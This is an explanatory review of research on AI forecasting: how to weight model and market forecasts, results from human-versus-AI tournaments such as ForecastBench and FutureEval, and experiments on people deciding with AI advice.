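The market scores 0.275 and the model 0.3075, so replacing the market with the model would make the forecasts worse. But the model errs badly only on the third question, and on the other three it moves the forecast in the right direction. The averages are E[de] = −0.0325 and E[d²] = 0.0975, so the best weight on the model is one third. The combined forecast then scores about 0.264, an improvement of about 0.011 over the market alone.

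Any positive weight below twice the best weight improves on the market. Here, that means any weight between zero and two thirds.

By the same algebra, a model should get a positive weight whenever the correlation between its errors and the market's is below the ratio of the market's typical error to the model's, which is the square root of the ratio of their scores. (The correlation is measured around zero, so shared bias counts as shared error.) In the example, the correlation is 0.83 and the ratio is 0.95, so the model gets a positive weight. Two sources can have a high raw error correlation, as Spiro's models did, and still be worth combining.

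### Evidence from almost 5,000 questions

The example uses a weight chosen after the answers were known, which no real forecaster can do. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether weights from past questions work on later ones. They gathered 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions, each with an outside forecast already available. These forecasts came from prediction markets for 2,941 questions, forecasting crowds for 1,513, and standard statistical models for the other 520, which concerned measured quantities such as economic statistics.

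Four open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the gpt-oss and Llama families then forecast the same questions. They used the question, the date and the resolution criteria, without news searches or the outside forecast.

The researchers went through the questions in date order and fitted weights using only those that had already resolved. They fitted one set of weights to all sources together and a separate set to each source. For a source with n resolved questions, its own set counted for n/(n + 50) of the final weights, so a source with few resolved questions relied mostly on the shared weights. They then recalibrated the combined forecast. They also recalibrated the outside forecast before comparing the two, so that recalibration alone would not make the combined forecast look better.

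| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0946 |
| Best combination of the four models | 0.0873 |
| Outside forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Outside forecast combined with the models | 0.0732 |

Adding the models improved the outside forecast by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%), even though the best model's score was 25% worse than the outside forecast's. The absolute gain is small, about what a forecaster loses on average by stating 35% when the true chance is 30%. More elaborate machine-learning methods did not do significantly better.

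The gain depended heavily on the outside forecast. It was about 0.005 for the crowd forecasting platform INFER and 0.004 for the market Manifold, but too small to distinguish from zero for the market Polymarket. Within markets and crowds, the models' combined weight averaged 0.20 on the quarter of questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 on the quarter with the most. Busy markets may already reflect most of what these models could add, although busy and quiet questions may also differ in other ways.

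There are two reasons for caution. The models made their forecasts after the events. The researchers used only questions dated at least a month after each model's training cutoff, but they could not rule out that some answers had leaked in. A check on 1,173 later questions, which they had held back, also didn't confirm the result. The gain there was 0.0023, close to the original, but its confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049 and so included zero.

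It is also unclear how far the result applies to current systems, which are much stronger and can search the news. They might add more information, or mostly repeat what traders using the same systems have already put into the price.

### Using a forecast of unknown quality

Someone who asks a new model a new kind of question has no past outcomes for estimating how much weight to give its forecast. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when that person can be certain of doing better, on average, by using the forecast.

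In the basic model, the truth is a number, such as the effect of a treatment, and the person and the AI each observe it with normally distributed error. The person can easily learn how closely the AI's forecasts follow her own by asking for many of them. Learning how closely they follow the truth is harder, because she must run experiments or wait for outcomes. So she assumes only that the AI's forecasts meet a minimum level of quality, and looks for a weight to give them that would lower her expected squared error at every level of quality she considers possible.

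If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she needs to assume very little. As long as the AI's forecasts have at least some known minimum of positive covariance with the truth, a small enough weight on them is safe. If the errors are positively correlated, a safe positive weight exists only when

γ < δ × v.

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is error. An expert with a v of 0.1 can tolerate only a quarter as much shared error as a novice with a v of 0.4. When the errors are positively correlated, the case for using the AI therefore depends largely on how poor the person's own judgement is. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation.

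Because her forecasts are already calibrated in this model, the condition requires only that the AI's forecasts have a higher covariance with the truth than with hers, even in the worst case. If she can't be sure of that, the AI may be doing little more than repeating her.

If she knew the AI's quality, she could benefit from any information it added to her own, as in Tiwari and colleagues' formula. A scored track record is valuable largely because it replaces the strict condition with this easier one. The strict condition is also demanding because it rules out any possible loss. Someone willing to risk a loss for an expected gain could use the AI more freely.

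Tiwari and colleagues found that a model's past results were a better guide than its stated confidence to which questions it would forecast better than the outside forecast. Given one question on which a model had beaten the outside forecast and one on which it had lost, a measure based on the model's past results rated the first higher 68% of the time. The model's stated confidence did so between 46% and 50% of the time, no better than chance.

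Byun and Wilder also measured the correlation between human and AI errors, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores people and AI systems on questions about the future, the correlation was 0.96. On 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to predict the size of an effect, it was 0.22. Both correlations are positive, which is the difficult case for their theory.

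The first figure deserves little weight. On yes-or-no questions, the human and AI errors both depend on the same chance outcome. The human forecasts also had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from always answering 50%. Ordinary forecasts are unlikely to be that bad, so the data may have been coded or selected in an unusual way. The survey figure is more informative because its outcomes are measured effects, although chance variation in the measurements still affects both errors.

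In the survey data, adding the AI's forecasts to the recalibrated human ones reduced the squared error from 0.00524 to 0.00510, or about 3%. Byun and Wilder then prompted the model to reason as a contrarian. Its own error rose by almost a quarter, but its errors were now negatively correlated with the human errors (−0.34), and the combined error fell to 0.00490. None of their other prompts made the correlation negative, and this one didn't do so on ForecastBench. They conclude that prompting is unreliable and that developers would have to train models to add what people lack.

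### Naive and fitted combinations

In a contest to predict fundraising by business ventures, combining people with AI did not beat the best AI. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. AI models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training read the same anonymous summaries and predicted which projects would raise the most. The models and managers compared the projects two at a time, and each investor ranked all 30. The researchers registered the predictions before the results came in.

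They scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the actual ranking, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, compared with 0.45 for the best investor and 0.19 for the managers' combined ranking. No crowd and no mixture of human and AI judgement scored above 0.74.

Tiwari and colleagues' result is compatible with this one, because combinations differ in how they set their weights. A naive combination fixes the weights in advance, usually as equal shares, while a fitted one estimates them from resolved questions and so gives a weight near zero to a source that has added nothing in the past.

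The venture figures show how much this can matter. The investors' rankings correlated with those of the top models at roughly 0.2 to 0.58. The following calculation, which Csaszar and colleagues don't report, uses their numbers to estimate the result of combining the best model with the best investor.

| Correlation between investor and model | Equal weights | Best possible weights | Investor's share in the best weights |
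|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 32% |

If the investor mostly agreed with the model, equal weights would lower the model's 0.74 to 0.67, and the best weighting would give her almost no weight. Even equal weights would help if she mostly disagreed with it. She should get positive weight only if the correlation between her forecasts and the model's is below 0.45/0.74, or about 0.61.

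Nobody could have fitted those weights at the time, or known which of the 19 models to trust, because every outcome arrived after the predictions were made. Claude models, which do well on common benchmarks, ranked near the bottom among the AI models. A mixture that loses to the best of 19 models may still beat the one a manager would have picked. With only 30 projects, luck probably also explains part of the winner's lead over the other models.

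Weights fitted to only a few outcomes partly reflect luck, so equal weights can be safer when the record is short. For the same reason, Tiwari and colleagues pulled each source's weights towards the general pattern.

With a longer record, fitted weights can do well even without including a strong forecaster. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used ForecastBench to compare 70 AI forecasters in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They divided the forecasters into 16 groups, with more than 1,000 shared questions in each group. They learned the weights on separate data and combined only models weaker than the strongest in each group. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model, and in all 16 at least one pair came within 5% of its score. Each group had about 70 pairs, so this is better evidence that good pairs exist than that anyone could identify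 one beforehand. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

### Keeping the forecasts independent

Even a well-fitted combination gains little if one source has already copied the other. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their forecasts with the outside forecast included in the models' prompt. The models' own average score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the most that they could add to the outside forecast fell by 53%, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The average gap between the two forecasts also shrank, from 13 percentage points to 7. The models probably moved towards the number in the prompt, so their forecasts reflected less of their own information, although the researchers note that imitation may not be the only cause. A second opinion from an AI is therefore likely to add more if the person asks for it before mentioning the first.

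Better models may also agree with people more. Peng and colleagues cite 2026 work by Jeddi and others in which more accurate AI forecasts correlated more closely with forecasts from human crowds. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both get closer to the truth also get closer to each other. It is a problem for combining their forecasts only if they also share their remaining mistakes.

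People can also copy AI. In a second study, Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The community had moved towards the three AI models' later forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models both tend to move towards the truth as evidence arrives. After Spiro allowed for the outcome, a ten-point gap between the models and the community was associated with only about 0.2 points of extra movement, which was not distinguishable from zero.

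This is weak evidence that people weren't copying. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Spiro reckons it would have needed about 500 questions to do so reliably. It also covered only unusually skilled forecasters in the first months after ChatGPT's launch, and used later models in place of the version available then. Forecasters now use AI for much of their research, so the same test on recent questions could give a different result.

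Spiro's third study averaged the errors of people and models within five topics, such as technology and health, to test whether both had the same biases on the same topics. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT, the two patterns of error had a correlation of 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models had learned human biases from their training data. On later questions the correlation was −0.28.

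However, there were only five topics, and the change between the periods was far from statistically significant. The later period had only 60 questions, six of them on health. The earlier match may also be partly due to chance, since both patterns came largely from the same questions. If an unusual number of technology questions happened to resolve "no", people and models would both appear to have given technology questions probabilities that were too high.

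## Tournaments between human and AI forecasters

The best public records of AI forecasting come from three contests in which AI systems forecast future events and organisers compare the results with human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. Metaculus runs FutureEval, which sets a team of AI systems ("bots") against a team of its professional forecasters ("Pros"), and the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. During 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up with very good human forecasters in all three, though each contest used a different group of humans for comparison.

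| | ForecastBench | FutureEval | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 per round, half from forecasting sites and markets, half generated from data series | 300 to 500 per season, written for the contest or taken from Metaculus | About 50 per season |
| People | 39 superforecasters, who forecast once, in July 2024 | 10 Pros with excellent records on Metaculus | Hundreds of volunteers |
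| Timing | One date per round | One short window per question | Entrants can update until a question closes |
| Score | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | Ratio of the two teams' probabilities | Accuracy relative to other entrants over a question's whole life |

The AI entrants are rarely plain chatbots. The system that led ForecastBench in July 2026 was built by a firm called Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out what is stale or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Simpler systems do worse. In spring 2026 Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, all with the same short prompt and most with a news search, and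 the best of them finished 18th out of 173. An ordinary chatbot's forecast is therefore likely to be less accurate than a tournament winner's. The difference may not last, since Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialised systems.

### Why live questions are better evidence

Researchers can test a model much faster on events that are already over, but such tests tend to overstate its skill. The answer may be in the model's training data, or a search may return an article that someone edited after the event. If a developer tries fifty versions of a system on the same old questions and reports the best one, its score is also partly luck. Metaculus (2026) points out that the answers to live questions can't have leaked into the training data, because nobody knows them yet.

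Old questions are still useful for building a forecaster. A firm can give its bot a snapshot of past data, change the instructions and rerun the same question as often as it likes. The Hindustan Times notes that no human forecaster can do this. The more a firm adjusts its bot this way, the less reliably its scores on old questions predict its performance on new ones.

An entrant can copy someone else's forecast even on live questions, so Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. ForecastBench instead gives its entrants a recent market price, which makes its scores harder to interpret.

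### FutureEval's narrowing gap

In spring 2026 the bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these, which Metaculus picked at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not get a bot selected. It combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

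For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the Pros gave it 70% and the bots 57%, the bots score about −20. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
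| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6 to 6 |

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons, and in Q2 2025 Metaculus put the one-sided p-value at 0.00001. By spring 2026 their lead was no longer statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.247). The Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on the other types, but some types had so few questions that these differences could easily be luck.

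The summer result is closer to zero, but it is not better evidence of a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies the wide interval in the table's last row. Pooling the two 2026 seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the bots a score of about −1, with an interval from about −4 to 2. The Pros could therefore be giving the right answer anywhere from about 4% more probability than the bots do to slightly less than the bots do.

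The best individual Pros also still beat the best individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in spring, and four did in summer. These rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does, because with so many bots, some will do well by chance.

If the Pros use AI for research, as many forecasters now do, neither season measured unaided human judgement. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the teams' scores on individual questions differed less than half as much in spring 2026 as in Q2 2025. This could be because the bots made fewer large mistakes, or because the two teams increasingly read the same AI-assisted research.

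### The parity claim

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts two years before the newest AI systems entered, so the two groups cannot be compared on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore adjusts every score for question difficulty. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* still put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

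In July the institute announced that several AI systems had probably already matched the superforecasters. It tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from Elon Musk's company xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the true accuracies were equal, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 14% of the time. That evidence is too weak to show a difference, but it doesn't show equality either, because a test on a small set of questions can easily miss a real gap. The human scores on market questions come from only 57 resolved questions.

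Cassi's system had also moved ahead of the superforecasters on market questions, the first publicly named AI system to do so. The Forecasting Research Institute considers these the better test of human-like skill, because they often concern one-off events. Questions generated from data series mostly require looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do well. On a provisional leaderboard for those questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

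The institute cautioned in the announcement that it thought the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, because many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially. It also said that its statistical method for comparing the results with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim eight days later. The company, which grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its main objection was that the human baseline dates from July 2024 and comes from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and teams did better than individuals in the tournaments of the 2010s.

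That seems a fair limit on the claim. The AI systems matched superforecasters under conditions that deprived the humans of some of their usual advantages. The comparison is also biased in the humans' favour in one way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that the human score is the median of a whole group, which usually beats most of the people in it. This matters less for Cassi, whose system also combines several forecasts.

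The age of the baseline may also affect the comparison. On market questions, the adjustment in effect compares how far superforecasters beat the markets of 2024 with how far AI systems beat the markets of 2026. It therefore understates the AI systems' relative skill if prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because of AI traders, and overstates it if prices have become less accurate.

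Good Judgment also thought the questions were too easy to look up. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment said its client work had not found language models equal to superforecasters, though it admitted that the sample was small. It also cited the Pros' large lead in FutureEval as support, but most of that lead was gone in Metaculus's spring results, published in September.

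New human forecasts would settle more of this than further argument about the old ones. The institute planned another superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but its results do not appear to be out yet. Good Judgment expects little from it unless the forecasters can update their forecasts, and would prefer an ongoing contest on questions posed by decision-makers.

### What repeating the market price would score

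For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. An entrant could do fairly well by repeating that price, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well. The author is pseudonymous and the analysis has had no formal review, but the author gives the method and links to the code.

On these questions the scoring rule subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose the market price is 70% on the day forecasts are due, a forecaster says 60%, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, so the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.07, and any score above zero is worse than the market's. The leaderboard then turns the average adjusted score s into an index on which higher is better:

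100 × [1 − √(s + C)].

Here C is the market's average squared error over all the questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. Repeating the market price from the day forecasts are due gives s = 0 and an index of 72.3. The price shown to entrants in the question is older and less accurate. A forecaster who only repeats this price gets s = 0.0076 and an index of 70.9, which is the copier line.

| Forecasts on market questions, August 2026 | Index |
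|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Repeating the price in the question | 70.9 |
| The institute's basic models, given the price | 68.1 |
| The institute's basic models, not given the price | 51.5 |

Three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster who simply copied the market price. Without access to that price, the institute's basic models, which lack the research tools of the leading systems, did little better than a forecaster who always answers 50%. When given the price, they would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged.

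Dominus then compared 527 forecasters, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with the market. Most (442) were significantly worse. Only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) looked significantly better, on a test that did not correct for the number of entries.

Ignoring that number is risky, because among hundreds of forecasters a few will beat the market by luck. About 437 of the 527 were so far behind that luck could not plausibly have put them ahead. If none of the other 90 had a real advantage, about two would still pass the uncorrected test by chance on average, and two did. Under the correction that Dominus used, a single outstanding entry would need a p-value of about 0.0001 if all 527 are counted, or about 0.0006 if only the 90 are. Neither Cassi nor the superforecasters came close, so no entry demonstrably beat the market.

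Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for the superforecasters and Cassi are still informative, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human benchmark in 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention by topping the same leaderboard, so luck may explain more of its lead.

The test was also harder than Dominus's summary suggests, because it compared entrants with the price on the day forecasts were due, not the older price in the question. Both leaders would look about 0.008 better against the older price. But a system that can search the web may have found the newer one.

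Other work also suggests that AI systems add little to busy markets, although a forecast can resemble the market price without being copied from it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, covers 25 ForecastBench rounds. It finds that leading models added almost no information to the price, and that this did not improve as the models grew. The superforecasters added far more in the single round they took part in. Tiwari and colleagues similarly found that models barely improved on Polymarket's prices.

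The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, using past events and controlling what the AI could know. According to Good Judgment, the AI only equalled the market, and its explanations described heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. This advantage was real but tiny, since a 92% forecast that comes true incurs a penalty of only 0.0064 Brier points.

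On this evidence, people who can consult a busy market therefore have little reason to expect an AI forecast to add much. Where no market exists, FutureEval is the more relevant contest because its bots do not receive a market price.

### The Metaculus Cup

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. In the spring Cup, people had taken the top two places and an AI system from the start-up Preseen had come third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

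The Cup rewards entrants for keeping their forecasts accurate for as long as possible, which suits a system that can check the news all day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes Preseen's system reading Amharic election results in Ethiopian government PDFs for one question and monitoring Vatican newsletters for another. Its author works with Preseen but thinks recent tournament results are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

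That caution seems right, because luck can matter a lot over fifty questions. Only two of the ten best people from spring were in the top ten partway through the summer Cup. The Cup's human entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. In that summer's FutureEval, where the people were Pros and nobody gained by constant updating, the top four individuals were all human.

Similar scores for AI and human forecasters could mean that AI is about to overtake people or that both are near a limit. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error comes from chance that nobody could foresee. Astral Codex Ten calls this a good test and predicts a decisive answer within two years. The results of the two FutureEval seasons of 2026 are consistent with either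 view. If the bots clearly and repeatedly beat the Pros, that would be strong evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction.

### Profits from prediction markets

AI developers also point to their betting profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, which began at $100,000, gained 6% between June and September.

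The first of these is less conclusive than it sounds. If every price on an exchange were fair, the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million would be at most 35 in 1.94 million, or about 1 in 55,000, whatever the betting strategy. Any one trader would be very unlikely to manage this by luck, but prediction markets have millions of users, and the public hears mostly about the winners. A full record of the bets would help to separate skill from luck, because many small successes are much harder to explain by chance than a few big ones.

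Profits also don't measure average accuracy, because a trader needs to be right only where it disagrees with the price. An AI system can look for such disagreements across hundreds of markets a week. When Astral Codex Ten asked the developer whether he could repeat his success, he said no, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits and competitors with similar systems had arrived. Returns like his show that some prices were badly wrong, and these returns should shrink as more AI systems trade.

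AI systems that forecast well can still bet badly. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI systems, had 56 systems bet on the football World Cup. By its account, 68% of them would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. It also reports that in 24% of bets the system went against the outcome it thought most likely. This is often sensible, although the company counts it as a fault. For example, a 25-cent contract that pays $1 if an event happens is a good purchase for someone who gives the event a 40% chance, even though it will probably lose.

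### Forecasting the effects of policies

Tournament questions are mostly about whether an event will happen. A government considering a policy needs to know what difference the policy would make. Vivalt (2026) tested AI on such questions in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She gave language models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results. The models could not search the web, and she tested each one only on studies whose findings first became public after its training data ended. These are tests on past events, but they are better protected than most against leaked answers.

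The full sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 questions from 21 papers. Errors are measured in standard deviations, so an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the usual spread in the outcome.

| Forecast of a study's effects, papers since May 2026 | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1, an older model | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
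| No effect | 0.040 |

Half of GPT-6 Astra's errors were smaller than 0.053 standard deviations. Its 80% ranges contained roughly 80% of the results and were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. Some of the error is chance variation in the studies themselves. After Vivalt subtracted this variation where she could, the squared error fell to 0.015.

The comparison is weak because predicting no effect, or the average effect of unrelated studies, takes no knowledge of the subject, and a specialist would surely do better than either. Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same studies, so her results show that the models have some ability to predict which interventions work, but not that they predict better than an economist. The questions also come from only 21 papers, and a few of those account for much of the error. Economists who write detailed plans may choose interventions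 whose effects are easier to predict than the effects of sweeping reforms.

Conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if one party won an election, seem harder for AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Even a good answer might not show the election's own effect, since a weak economy could cause both the party's victory and the crash. To study this, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real election.

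### Questions about the distant future

No tournament has yet shown how well AI forecasts events several years ahead, because capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, and that these were mostly the shortest-range ones. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. This is only an opinion, though it is more interesting because Mantic would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

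Agreement between forecasters is sometimes the only available check on a forecast. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. This agreement suggests that the AI systems reason much as a good forecaster would. It is weak evidence that any of the forecasts is right, because all three could share a mistake, such as giving too little weight to faster medical research.

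Forecasts about AI itself may be a special case, since both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

### What the scores leave out

As in the IARPA tournament, organisers supply the questions in all three contests, so entrants get no credit for asking good ones. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions and then answer them. That does not show that they choose good questions. Researchers could test this by asking decision-makers to compare questions from people and AI systems without knowing which were which, and by checking later which questions had pointed to something that mattered.

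The contests also provide little evidence about who notices that a situation has changed. ForecastBench and FutureEval take forecasts at a fixed moment, so entrants get no credit for spotting a surprise the next day. The Cup does reward updating, but entrants can already tell from each question what to watch. A bank analyst has to realise without such prompts that a minor story about deposits is now the most important one in the news, or that a dramatic story changes nothing. Good Judgment says superforecasters showed the second skill when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. Traders in futures markets swung towards expecting interest rates to stop rising, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. One episode that a company picks from its own history can't establish a general advantage, but it illustrates an ability that tournaments rarely measure,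 although they could.

Accurate forecasts do not necessarily help the people who receive them. Telling the Future argues that a single probability is more useful to researchers who study accuracy than to someone making a decision, who also needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. AI systems can easily answer such follow-up questions, which may be more valuable than a small gain in accuracy.

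People may also ignore a forecast they have good reason to respect. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the best bots forecast roughly as well as the best people. He asked two bots how likely a US–China treaty to slow AI development was, which is something his own movement is working towards. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what they are good at, and admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views. He may have been right, since nobody has tested these systems on questions of that kind. To find out whether forecasts improve decisions, researchers would have to give them to some decision-makers and not others, and compare the results.

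## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Researchers can measure how AI advice affects people's judgement by randomly giving different people different advice. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues did this with forecasting in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). In November 2023, 991 people predicted six numbers for the following month, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of commercial flights operating worldwide. Everyone had a chatbot and had to use it at least once.

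One group used GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model, instructed not to give forecasts. The researchers scaled the errors so that they could average them across questions with different units.

| Average error (lower is better) | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
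|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Flawed assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Errors were 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the flawed one. The flawed assistant's apparent lead came from one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, which is the amount of computing its network does per second. Many people probably confused this with Bitcoin's price in dollars and answered far too low. Users of the flawed assistant gave a median forecast about 100,000 times higher, which happened to be closer. Without that question, errors were 41% lower with the good assistant and 29% lower with the flawed one. The researchers dropped the question only after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two assistants is uncertain, but errors were lower with both than in the control group whether or not the question was included.

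### Learning or copying

It is surprising that the flawed assistant helped at all, because its own forecasts were poor. When the researchers asked it for forecasts directly, it was further from the truth than the good assistant on all six questions, and on one it was 471% too high. But its users had smaller errors than the good assistant's users on three questions. One was the number of flights, where its own forecast was 46% too high and the good assistant's was 4% too low. People therefore can't simply have copied a standard answer. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder. Seeing a number of roughly the right size may also have kept people from making wild guesses, which have a large effect on an average error.

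The trial can't show whether people learned anything, because nobody recorded a forecast before consulting the assistant or made new ones without it afterwards. The control group's model was weaker and didn't give forecasts, so either difference could explain the result. The trial also had no group without AI, although the researchers think it unlikely that the assistants made people forecast worse than they would have alone.

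The flawed assistant may also have given its users correlated errors. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the group's median forecast was 0.28 with the flawed assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the good assistant. The flawed assistant made the crowd less accurate even though it improved the average individual's accuracy. This could happen if it prevented wild guesses, which barely affect a median, and pushed many people in the same wrong direction. This evidence is fragile, because the flawed assistant's users had the best median when the Bitcoin question was included. But *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fügener and others in which AI advice also raised individual accuracy while lowering the crowd's.

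No one seems to have published a comparable trial with a model from 2025 or 2026. The result may not carry over to newer models, because today's best AI forecasters roughly match very good human ones and an ordinary user has less to add. Schoenegger and colleagues compare the situation to chess, where human help improved machines' play for about ten years and then no longer did.

### Are two better than the better one?

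People advised by an AI can make better decisions than they would alone, but worse ones than the AI would make alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measured effects. It compared each combination with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

On average, the combination of people and AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved performance when people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that combinations also did worse on average in tasks that required a decision but did better in tasks that required creating something, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

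These patterns make sense if people who know more than the AI can recognise its mistakes, and people who know less overrule it at the wrong times. In creative work, a person and an AI can also each do the part they are good at, but a decision usually has one answer, so somebody has to judge which is right when they disagree.

Vaccaro and colleagues' standard is right for a manager who could let the AI decide alone. Someone who has to make the decision herself needs to know whether she does better with the AI than without it, and she can do better even when the combination fails that standard. The standard is also slightly too strict in small experiments, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck.

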